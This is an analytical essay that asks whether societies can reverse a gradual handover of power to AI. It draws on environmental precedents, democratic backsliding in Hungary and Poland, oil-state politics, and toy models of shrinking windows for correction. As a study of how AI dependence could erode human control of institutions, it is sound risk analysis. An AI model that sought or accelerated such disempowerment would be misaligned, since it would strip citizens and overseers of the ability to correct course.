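| Groundwater | costly | users of each aquifer | irrigating farmers | decades | in some places |
| Climate change | once costly, now often cheap | all large emitters | fuel producers and their workers | decades | hardly |

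The number of parties that had to act explains surprisingly little about which harms were reversed. Canada could have saved the cod almost alone but failed, while nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol. The cost of substitutes explains more, since all three successes had an affordable substitute that did the same job. But leaded petrol stayed in use for half a century despite alternatives, so having a substitute is not enough. Seven cases are also too few to separate one cause from another.

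Regulation can also lead companies to develop substitutes. The chemical company DuPont stopped looking for replacements for CFCs around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the search in 1986. It then had a product to sell in place of CFCs. The makers of the lead additive had no substitute to sell and fought regulation for decades, as fuel producers still do. When losses fall on a small group, its members are dangerous opponents, but there are few enough of them to compensate or win over. Newfoundland's fishers had no other trade to turn to, which made it harder for ministers to act in time.

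Delay between cause and harm makes all of this worse because the people who would pay for prevention know who they are and what it will cost, but those who would benefit often don't, as the European Environment Agency observes.

### Why these cases don't give a success rate

The seven cases refute Adams's claim that people avoid every slow disaster they can foresee. They can't show how often people succeed, in part because "success" can mean several things. People didn't restore everything they had lost in any of the seven cases, but in four, counting the cod, they eventually made deep cuts in the cause of the harm. The success rate therefore ranges from zero to 57%, depending on the definition.

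People also study disasters more than they study averted harms. Suppose that societies avert 80 of 100 foreseen harms, and that historians write about half of the disasters but only one in twenty of the averted harms. The histories would describe ten disasters and four successes, a success rate of 29% instead of the true 80%. *Late lessons from early warnings* has this bias by design. Its second volume describes its cases as "instances where early warnings existed but no preventive actions were taken", as quoted by Holdrege in a piece of the same title. Many contributors to the first volume had also taken part in the events they described, as the European Environment Agency acknowledges. That gave them detailed knowledge, but also a reason to think their warnings had deserved more attention.

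The opposite error is to count every false alarm as a disaster averted. In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 hazards that critics had called false alarms and judged only four to be cases of unnecessary regulation. This suggests that false alarms are rarer than critics think, but the list came from complaints about excessive caution, so it can't give a rate for warnings in general either. These cases don't refute Schubert's more modest claim that forecasters underestimate how people will respond, because testing it would require the forecasts as well as the outcomes.

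### How delegation to AI compares

Delegation to AI has all four features that Levin and colleagues list, if those who fear a point of no return are right. The people who worry about it use AI themselves, no world authority can limit it, and the savings come before the losses. In 1925 an Ohio health official who privately agreed that lead was dangerous feared that restrictions on it would end human progress, and he invoked the need to "survive among the nations". Advocates of rapid AI development now make the same argument about rival states.

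In some respects AI would be easier to control than pollution. Only a few companies make the most advanced models, as only a few made CFCs, and those companies could sell tools that advise people instead of replacing them. Delegating to AI also leaves no lasting residue like lead in soil. Countries that agreed on limits could restrict trade in chips and AI services with those that refused. But governments that expect to gain more from AI than that trade is worth will stay out of the agreement, like the last country in the treaty example when giving up CFCs cost 12.

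Measuring the lead in children's blood helped societies act on lead pollution, but nobody has an equally clear measure of the influence people lose to AI. It also helped that refrigerators cool just as well without CFCs, whereas an office that takes decisions back from AI may have to accept slower and more expensive work.

The most important difference between pollution and a gradual handover of government work to AI is that polluted societies kept their ability to legislate. Polluters did influence governments, sometimes for decades. In 1936, American regulators even ordered competitors to stop criticising the safety of leaded petrol. But pollution did not take work away from voters, officials or judges. Americans were better equipped to act against lead in the 1970s than in 1925, because they had founded an environmental agency in 1970 and independent scientists had studied the problem.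 Fifty years of delay had seriously harmed their health but had not reduced their political power. If a government spends the same fifty years handing its drafting, enforcement and expert advice to AI systems, its citizens may find it harder to change course at the end than at the beginning.

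## Gradual erosion of democracy and its reversals

In democratic backsliding, elected governments erode democratic institutions, usually through a series of legal steps. It is a closer precedent for gradual disempowerment than lead or acid rain because it weakens voters' power to replace their government. People lose influence over their state a little at a time, often in plain view, and in some countries they have later won it back.

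### Steps that each look legal

During the Cold War, democracies often ended in a coup. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that coups had become much rarer. Five elected leaders suspended their constitutions to seize more power in the 1990s, but only one did between 2000 and 2013. Elected leaders now more often use legal means to weaken the checks on their power one by one, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement.

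In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and passed more than 500 laws in its first two years. A new penal code let the state prosecute journalists who discussed subjects it considered controversial. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over judges, and within six months more than 3,000 of them had lost their posts. In Ecuador, 82% of voters endorsed President Rafael Correa's plan for an assembly to write a new constitution. Correa's party later won 73% of the seats in the legislature, which abolished presidential term limits.

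The government can present each step as the people's will because voters or their representatives approve it. Some steps also have merit. Erdoğan's reforms weakened unelected generals and officials, so even critics saw the reforms as partly democratic.

Opponents therefore disagree about when to act. *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, from Political Violence at a Glance, asks whether Erdoğan was already an autocrat in 2007, in 2011, or only when he became president in 2014. People who protest early look alarmist, and those who wait may have fewer judges and newspapers on their side, or may have got used to the change. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021), a study of sixteen cases, concluded that such small abuses "divide and disorient oppositions". It also identified polarization and the ruler's control of the legislature as causes of backsliding.

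### Why voters let it happen

Voters could remove the government after any of the early steps, so it is puzzling that they often don't. Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, modelled citizens who face an incumbent that takes every opportunity to make itself harder to remove. They found two ways in which democracy erodes:

- Under what they call populism, citizens like the incumbent so much that they knowingly accept the erosion.
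- Under polarization, citizens oppose the incumbent whoever the challenger is, so it can stay in office only by weakening democracy.

In the model, democracy is safe when citizens find opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive, and when they let more appealing incumbents gain some security in office. The second condition presumably matters because a government that can keep power by being liked has less reason to rig the rules. Under populism, voters notice the harm but judge that the government is worth it.

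A made-up example, simpler than their model, shows why that judgment is easy to make early on. An opposition starts with 40% of the vote and gains 2 points at each election as people tire of the government. In a fair contest it needs more than 50% to win. But after each election the government raises the share the opposition needs, for example by redrawing districts in its own favour.

| Steps taken | Opposition's vote | Must exceed, if each step adds 3 points | Must exceed, if each step adds half a point |
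|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 46% | 59% | 51.5% |
| 6 | 52% | 68% | 53% |
| 7 | 54% | 71% | 53.5% |

The first five steps change no result, because the opposition would have lost anyway. After the sixth, a majority votes against the government, but the government stays in office. If each step adds half a point, the opposition wins one election later than it would have in a fair contest. If each step adds 3 points, the opposition falls further behind every time, even as it becomes more popular.

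To prevent the gradual erosion of democracy, voters would have to punish a government they like for steps that haven't yet hurt anyone. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether Americans would do so. They asked a nationally representative sample to choose between hypothetical candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. In choices that resembled real elections, only about 3.5% of voters abandoned their preferred candidate for this reason. If a candidate who would otherwise win 52% to 48% lost 3.5% of those supporters to the rival, the candidate would still win with 50.2%.

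Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, a 2017 race for Congress in Montana. The Republican candidate, who won, assaulted a reporter the day before election day. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare votes cast before the assault with those cast after it. Graham told the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, that polarization raises the stakes of an election, and that voters mind undemocratic conduct less when one candidate is much closer to them on the issues.

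Most Americans tell pollsters that democracy is the best form of government. The experiment is better evidence because voters had to give something up, which poll respondents don't. But it can't show how voters would react to years of news about a real government's abuses.

### Counting the declines

The best-known count comes from V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries on hundreds of attributes, and V-Dem combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, freedom of speech and association, the rule of law, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the government. To find countries in decline, V-Dem looks for yearly drops of more than 0.01 in a narrower index of electoral democracy and counts them as an episode of decline once they add up to more than 0.1.

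In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 44 countries moving towards autocracy in 2025 and 18 moving towards democracy, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and democracy has since broken down in 15 of them. V-Dem did not identify the decline in eight of the other 13 until 2025 or 2026, so those declines may have further to go.

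The ratio of 15 to 28 overstates the danger in one respect, because it excludes ten countries that are now recovering from a decline. Nine of them began as democracies, and seven of those nine are democracies today. Adding these nine gives 17 autocracies out of 37 countries, or 46% instead of 54%. Even this count leaves out episodes that have ended. South Korea left the list after defending its democracy against a president who tried to impose martial law. Russia and Turkey are also left out, because their declines ended in stable autocracy.

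Andrew Little and Anne Meng objected in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the experts may have judged more harshly as worry about democracy spread. They looked at things anyone can count, such as how often governments lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are jailed or killed. They found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. Treisman (2021) also thought the alarm was exaggerated and estimated a very low risk of breakdown in the United States.

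V-Dem researchers replied that they had found little evidence that experts were rating more harshly. Bermeo's history suggests another reason why expert ratings and counts of events might disagree. If leaders weaken democracy through laws about judges and broadcasters instead of coups and ballot stuffing, counts of coups and fraud will fall while democracy gets worse. The experts' standards could also become more lenient, as people who have watched a long decline come to expect less.

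How far democracy has declined in the United States depends on what researchers measure. V-Dem records a drop of 0.218 since 2023, the fourth largest among current declines that did not follow a recent period of democratization. It attributes the drop to weaker checks on the president and attacks on free speech and civil rights. Its ratings of American elections have barely changed, and it still classifies the country as a democracy. Researchers still dispute the size of the worldwide trend, but this matters less for countries such as Hungary, because anyone can read the laws there.

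### Recoveries that don't last

Nord and four co-authors had earlier studied reversals since 1900 in *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025). They call a decline a U-turn if a move towards democracy begins within five years of the decline ending. By this definition, 52% of all declines up to 2023 became U-turns, as did 73% of those in the last thirty years. The definition is broad, because it includes dictatorships that became harsher and then relaxed.

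The legal scholar Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, reports that nearly 70% of the study's 102 U-turns ended in democracy. Of the 39 countries where democracy had broken down completely, 33 (85%) restored it. That rate covers only countries where a recovery had already begun and excludes broken-down democracies where none did.

In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr replied that most recoveries are brief. According to Scheppele's summary, 90% of the democracies that reversed a decline in the last thirty years declined again within five years. If 73% of declines reverse and 90% of those reversals fail, about 7% of declines end in a lasting recovery. This figure is rough because the two percentages describe different groups of countries.

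A new decline may also stop short of a breakdown, and it may be reversed in turn. Zambia's opposition won the 2021 election and restored democracy by 2022, but V-Dem now classifies the country as a borderline autocracy again. The record therefore supports the claim that societies get repeated chances to correct a harm, but gives much less support to the idea that one successful correction will last.

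### Hungary's sixteen years

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution alone. V-Dem classified Hungary as a liberal democracy at the time, but since 2018 has classified it as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds elections that are not free and fair. Hungary's score fell by 0.451 between 2009 and 2025, an average of only 0.028 a year. The total drop was the largest among the current declines that did not follow a recent period of democratization. If a country's electoral index fell by 0.028 a year, V-Dem would take four years, the length of a Hungarian parliamentary term, to count it as declining.

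Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026) describes how Fidesz wrote a new constitution and filled the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service and the media regulator with loyalists, many of them on terms of nine or twelve years. In 2011 Fidesz lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which removed hundreds of senior judges at once. The EU's highest court ruled this unlawful in 2012 and Hungary reversed it in 2013, but by then Fidesz had reshaped the judiciary.

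The opposition lost three elections under the new system. On 12 April 2026, Tisza, a centre-right party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 53.2% of the list vote to Fidesz's 38.6%, on a record turnout of about 79%. Orbán conceded that night. Fidesz had written electoral rules that favour the largest party, and those rules gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats. A strictly proportional system would have given it about 106, short of the 133 it needed to amend the constitution.

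Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, names corruption as a primary reason Fidesz lost support. This fits Graham and Svolik's finding that few people vote on democratic principle alone. *Democracy in Trouble* compared democracies that survived leaders who undermined them with similar democracies that did not, and found that the leaders in the surviving democracies had made critical errors. A more careful government might have lasted longer.

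Magyar became prime minister on 9 May. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which bars Orbán from returning. It also voted to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, which had broad powers to investigate journalists and civic groups. On 13 July it passed a larger constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). The amendment did four main things:

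- It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán-era appointee who could have delayed new laws.
- It made constitutional judges retire at 70, which removed the court's president, a long-time ally of Orbán.
- It limited members of parliament to 12 years' service, again counting past terms.
- It created an office to investigate corruption and recover public assets.

Sulyok signed the amendment, saying that respect for the letter of the law left him no choice (The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026)). Hungary's new president is András Baka, whom Orbán's government had removed as head of the Supreme Court. In November the Constitutional Court elected a new president of its own, and Hungary appointed a new chief prosecutor to lead the drive against corruption (Euronews' *Hungary appoints new prosecutor for anti-graft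 drive after Orbán fall* (2026)). The EU has released €4.2 billion in frozen funds.

Changing the people and habits inside these institutions takes longer. Scheppele points out that no new leader arrives with a replacement government or judiciary. Magyar has to work with officials who served Orbán, and with very little money. Sons of two Fidesz politicians kept senior posts in the prosecution service until this month, according to Pester Lloyd's *Söhne von Kövér und Kontrát abgesetzt* (2026). Carothers expects public assets to be recovered slowly, partly because Fidesz made much of its corruption legal.

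### Repair by the same methods

Critics say Magyar is copying Orbán. Both rewrote the constitution with one party's votes, and both used a retirement age to remove judges. The 12-year limit on serving in parliament mainly affects the opposition. Gergely Gulyás, who leads the Fidesz group, cannot sit in the next parliament, while a Tisza member who first entered in 2026 can stay until 2038.

Magyar replies that voters gave him a mandate to remove Sulyok, since he had repeatedly promised to do so. But Bermeo observed that leaders who dismantle democracy by legal steps also claim a mandate, so having one doesn't show whether a leader is restoring democracy or dismantling it. The better defence is that waiting would have left the old system in control. An official whom Fidesz appointed in 2025 to a nine-year term would have stayed until 2034, past the next election. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's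 Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissals perilous but necessary.

The new government shows some signs of accepting limits. The eight-year rule applies to Magyar too. In September he and the new president, Baka, disagreed over who should be chief prosecutor, according to Pester Lloyd's *Präsident und Premier uneins* (2026), so Baka is apparently not a mere loyalist. Global Rift proposes a harder test, which is whether courts can rule against Tisza and whether Fidesz can compete fairly in 2030. Until then, nobody can say with confidence that Hungary has recovered.

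In Poland, the new government lacked such power. The Law and Justice party began weakening the courts and public media in 2015. A coalition led by Donald Tusk replaced it after the October 2023 election but held only 248 of 460 seats, 28 short of the number needed to override a presidential veto. President Andrzej Duda was an ally of Law and Justice, and in 2025 voters elected Karol Nawrocki, whom the party also backed, to succeed him.

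| | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Previous government's time in office | 16 years | 8 years |
| New government's share of seats | 71%, one party | 54%, a coalition |
| Can amend the constitution alone | yes | no |
| President from the old government's side | left after ten weeks | could veto laws until 2025, as can his successor |

In Poland, Tusk's government could replace the managers of public television, but it could not pass a law on the courts without the president's signature. V-Dem's score for Poland has risen by 0.228 since 2022 but remains below its 2015 level. Hungary has been able to change its rules faster, despite twice as many years of damage, because one party there can rewrite the constitution alone. Its voters must trust that party not to abuse the power that Orbán abused. No Polish party has that power, which slows the repair but would also slow the next attempt to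 weaken democracy.

### What an election could do about AI

Hungary strongly supports the view that slow change gives societies time to reverse harm. For sixteen years its government took legal steps meant to outlast it. Voters then removed that government in an election, and parliament undid several of the steps within months. The political scientist Javier Corrales argues in the interview *Prof. Corrales* that even heavily manipulated elections can stay competitive. Bermeo also thought that modern backsliding was easier to reverse than older kinds.

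The timetable is less encouraging, because the opposition needed four elections, held four years apart. If gradual disempowerment takes five to ten years, a country with the same electoral calendar will hold one or two elections, perhaps three, in that time.

Hungarians could also blame Orbán for corruption and vote him out by choosing Magyar. Suppose instead that successive governments from both main parties have each handed more benefits decisions to AI to save money. Voters can replace the ministers, but the AI systems will keep deciding claims unless a party offers to return those decisions to officials and can still run the benefits office without AI.

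The Hungarian election also worked because votes still decided who governed, and officials, judges and police officers accepted the result. Orbán's state needed those people, as well as its citizens' work and taxes. A government that relied on machines instead would have less to fear from ignoring an election.

The recovery also drew on people who remembered the earlier system. Baka had led the country's highest ordinary court before Orbán's government removed him. Because only sixteen years had passed, many of the lawyers and journalists who lost influence after 2010 were still working in 2026. Most of Hungary's judges and lawyers had kept practising law during that time, whereas caseworkers called back after sixteen years away would be out of practice.

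## Whether the power to correct shrinks as the process advances

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could weaken the conditions that let Hungarians vote out their government, and so "subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". If they are right, delay lets the harm grow and leaves people with less power to undo it.

### How AI could weaken each lever

A strike works because the employer loses money while the staff stay away. If an AI system can do their work, the employer loses little and the union has little to bargain with. Workers may not lose this power steadily. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation begins and collapse before it is complete. In that model, workers have the most bargaining power shortly before they lose it, when rising pay gives them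 little reason to strike.

Lower wages would also reduce people's power as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Shoppers can boycott a company, and most firms make what people will pay for. If wages shrink and nothing replaces them, firms will increasingly serve whoever still has money, including other firms and their AI systems.

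Governments that rely on their citizens' taxes have a reason to educate them and give them a say. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this reliance was a major cause of more responsive government. If most revenue came from AI companies' profits, a government would lose less by neglecting everyone else.

Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order, overthrow the government or let others overthrow it. Automated weapons would remove much of that safeguard, and automated surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it grew.

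The formal rules of voting might change least. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Citizens who wanted to object would struggle to understand the resulting laws.

Finally, officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. A caseworker can see that a rule produces an absurd result, and an auditor can ask the caseworker to explain a decision. An AI system's decisions may be too complex for people to review without another AI system, and review would become harder as people's skills faded.

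These are arguments about incentives. They give reasons to expect each lever to weaken, but they don't establish how far or how soon.

### When one institution has to rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same connections that people usually expect to keep institutions in check, such as the state's regulation of markets. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public opinion. Governments did eventually restrict and tax smoking heavily, so in this case the check worked, but late.

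A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government instead polices AI-generated propaganda, it gains power over what voters read before an election.

Kulveit has since complained that critics play a shell game, answering a concern about one institution by appealing to another. They say the state will redistribute wealth if people lose economic power. They say culture and democratic institutions will prevent the state from ceasing to respond to citizens. When told that culture may drift too, they appeal to the economy or the government. Kulveit grants that each answer is reasonable alone, but objects that all these institutions would be losing their need for people at the same time.

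The objection is strong if the safeguards share a cause of failure. Suppose there are three, each with a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 12.5% if they fail independently, but 50% if a shared cause means they always fail together. But a critic who names several institutions may believe that several will keep working. Kulveit's objection doesn't prove that they will fail together, and the best evidence on that comes from governments that have already stopped needing one thing from their citizens.

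### States that live on oil

Some governments get so much money from oil that they hardly need to tax their people. Political scientists call them rentier states, and many believe that oil money helps autocrats stay in power. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011), which used data going back to 1800, found no general tendency for oil and other natural resources to hold back democracy.

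Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it, or at five times the rate when the researchers counted only larger producers as oil countries.

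Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to hold back democracy only in the 1970s, because that was when governments nationalised their oil industries and took profits that foreign companies had previously kept. This timing supports the argument about taxes but isn't conclusive, since other researchers think that events peculiar to the Middle East and North Africa produced the pattern. But Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, also found that changes in government revenue, rather than resource income as such, drove the effect. They blame poor revenue data for much of the disagreement among researchers.

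Countries that were already democratic have done better. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries, after its oil discoveries had peaked, with a weighted mix of countries that had looked similar beforehand but had no such oil shock. On average, the oil countries' level of democracy was 8% lower than that of their comparison groups, but India and Colombia, which had been fairly democratic before the peak, showed no significant change. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) also found apparent evidence of harm across 100 developing countries when they did not account for the countries' existing institutions.

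Guyana, where companies recently found an enormous amount of oil, is a newer test. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, concludes that oil has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics, though Guyana has exported oil only since 2020. Their *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* says that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Ross (2015) called the evidence for that narrower claim robust.

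Citizens can also regain lost leverage over their governments. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* followed 36 countries for twenty years after their oil production peaked, and found that governments became more accountable to their citizens as production fell.

Oil money therefore seems to protect autocrats more reliably than it destroys democracies. This is moderately reassuring for established democracies, but India and Colombia are only two countries. Oil also weakens only one of the levers, since an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army.

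### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after people who bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. They expect that once AI does the work, most people will bring in no money, and the powerful will have little reason to pay for schools or wages.

Drago and Laine propose a warning sign that anyone can check. They would conclude that the curse was taking hold if other governments came to rely on AI companies for revenue the way Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

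They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it can replace soldiers and officials. Because AI will not run out, they also expect no recovery like the one that followed falling oil production. But they overstate how well the oil studies apply to AI. They cite Masi and Ricciuti for what happens after a country discovers oil, but that study's main results start at the peak of discoveries, when rulers may fear that the money will run out. A reader in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, two of the essay's examples, differ in too many ways to show what good institutions can achieve.

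It also matters who receives the profits. In Andersen and Ross's account, oil did little political harm while foreign companies kept most of the money. Private companies now own the leading AI systems, so governments would receive only a share of the profits through taxes. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would depend heavily on them, and citizens might lose influence to those companies rather than to the state. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely but severe outcome.

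The essay compares two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and neither ruler needed the people's taxes. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to keep the peace, and that Oman is a clear case.

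People in oil states who had lost one way to pressure their government could still use another, such as the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would still work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. If they are right, the record of oil states understates the danger from AI.

### A window that closes

An invented example shows how much a shrinking power to correct would matter. Suppose a society's dependence on AI, *D*, starts at 5% and doubles every three years. Reversing it takes an effort of *kD*, where *k* measures how hard reversal is, and the society's capacity to act is 1 − *D*. The society can reverse its dependence while *kD* is less than 1 − *D*, or equivalently, while *D* is below 1/(1 + *k*).

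With *k* = 1, the chance to correct ends when *D* reaches 50%, after about 10 years. With *k* = 3, it ends at 25%, after about 7 years. If capacity stays at 1 however dependent the society becomes, the limit for *k* = 3 is 33%, reached after about 8 years. The table adds doubling times of 20 months, which matches the recent growth of OpenAI's user count, and 40 months, which matches the recent growth in the share of American adults who use generative AI.

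| Difficulty of reversal | Capacity to act | Years left if *D* doubles every 20 months | Every 3 years | Every 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | shrinks | 5.5 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| *k* = 3 | shrinks | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| *k* = 3 | stays at 1 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 9.1 |

If dependence doubles every three years, a response lag of 7.5 years is too long in only one of the three cases, where reversal is hard and capacity shrinks. The same lag is too long in all three cases if the doubling time is 20 months, and in none if it is 40 months. With a three-year doubling time, if nobody sees a credible sign of harm until *D* reaches 10%, three years have already passed and the lag is too long in every case.

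The loss of capacity matters less than its prominence in the argument suggests. With a three-year doubling time, it shortens the window for reversal by about 1.2 years when *k* is 3, and by 3 years when *k* is 1. When reversal is hard, the window closes before capacity has fallen very far. The speed of adoption and the difficulty of reversal can each make a larger difference.

To find out which case applies, researchers would have to measure four things:

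- **Dependence:** what share of its decisions could an organisation not take back within, say, a month?
- **Growth:** how quickly is that share rising?
- **Difficulty:** how much do trial shutdowns and actual reversals cost?
- **Capacity:** can people still make institutions change course?

The capacity to correct harm is the hardest to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how well ordinary democratic means still influence outcomes, what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Strikes would allow a more direct test. If they won fewer concessions in jobs that AI can do, but not in other jobs, that would be good evidence that workers were losing leverage.

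The example also assumes that capacity falls in proportion to dependence. In the wage model, capacity would stay steady or even rise at first, then drop suddenly, so early measurements would look reassuring.

### The case that people will resist

Dependence in this example grows at a constant rate whatever people think of it, so Jedlička's complaint that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance applies here too. He argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widely believed forecast of disempowerment could cause the resistance that prevents it.

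Beliefs can also lead people to organise. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He also draws on reactance theory in psychology, which holds that people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to restore it.

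His criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss the state, culture and democracy as possible checks and explain why each might backfire. They also propose remedies, such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, though they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. But they leave a real gap by never working out when resistance would be strong enough to win.

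Whether resistance helps depends on when it begins. If it begins when *D* reaches 20%, after six years, and slows the doubling time from three years to six, the three windows lengthen from 10, 7 and 8.2 years to about 13.9, 7.9 and 10.4. All three are then longer than a 7.5-year lag. If resistance begins only at 40%, after nine years, it is too late to help in both cases where *k* is 3.

Jedlička accepts that disempowerment might proceed for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that does not guarantee they will escape another. The screenwriters won their strike while the studios still needed them, so it is good evidence about the early stages of disempowerment but weak evidence about the late ones.

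### Whether votes keep their force

Another reply is that voters hold legal authority regardless of what they earn. Pensioners are the best evidence. Most do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend enormous sums on them, partly because they vote. A parliament could likewise tax an AI company even if no voter had a job. People can also benefit from an institution without understanding it, as shareholders do when they collect dividends from companies they barely follow.

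Governments support pensioners who no longer work, which is a serious problem for the claim that governments look after people mainly because they need them. But pensioners live among workers who include their own children and who expect to retire one day, and human officials pay the pensions. No country has yet tried to maintain voters' authority when the state needs hardly any of them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

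Formal authority can also outlast the ability to use it. British monarchs live very comfortably and may still legally refuse to approve an act of parliament, but none has done so since 1708. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar future for everyone, called "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich and keep voting but no longer make the important decisions.

Voters therefore have good reason to use their authority while most officials, judges and police officers are still human. For example, a law giving every family the right to have a person decide its benefits claim is easier to enforce while there are caseworkers to make the decision and judges who can follow the reasoning.

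### AI as an aid to correction

AI might also make people more able to act. An independent AI system could read every refusal a benefits office issued and flag suspicious patterns for auditors, which no team of people could do as cheaply. Researchers have done less to test this use than to test whether AI can help people agree.

The best-known trial is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts statements the group might share, and another predicts how strongly the members will endorse each draft. The members criticise the result, and the system revises it.

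The study's 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups that used the system became less divided, while groups that discussed the questions without a mediator did not. A citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the country's population produced similar results. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the first statements gave majority and minority views their fair weight, but the revised ones leaned towards the minority.

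A 56% preference is a modest lead over human mediators, and AI's greater benefit is that it can serve far more groups at once. But unlike an AI supplier, nobody in these groups stood to lose a profitable contract if the others agreed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises another objection, from the political theorist Volpe, that a system built to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, to let people reason together freely.

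*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI would run it, and sceptics of AI were especially reluctant. A citizens' assembly on AI that used an AI mediator could therefore under-represent the people with the strongest objections.

Participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this demand on people's attention as the limit on such systems, and explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates as a possible remedy. A faithful delegate could speak for someone who has no time to attend, but a citizen who never reads what the delegate said can't tell whether it was faithful, and has handed one more decision to AI.
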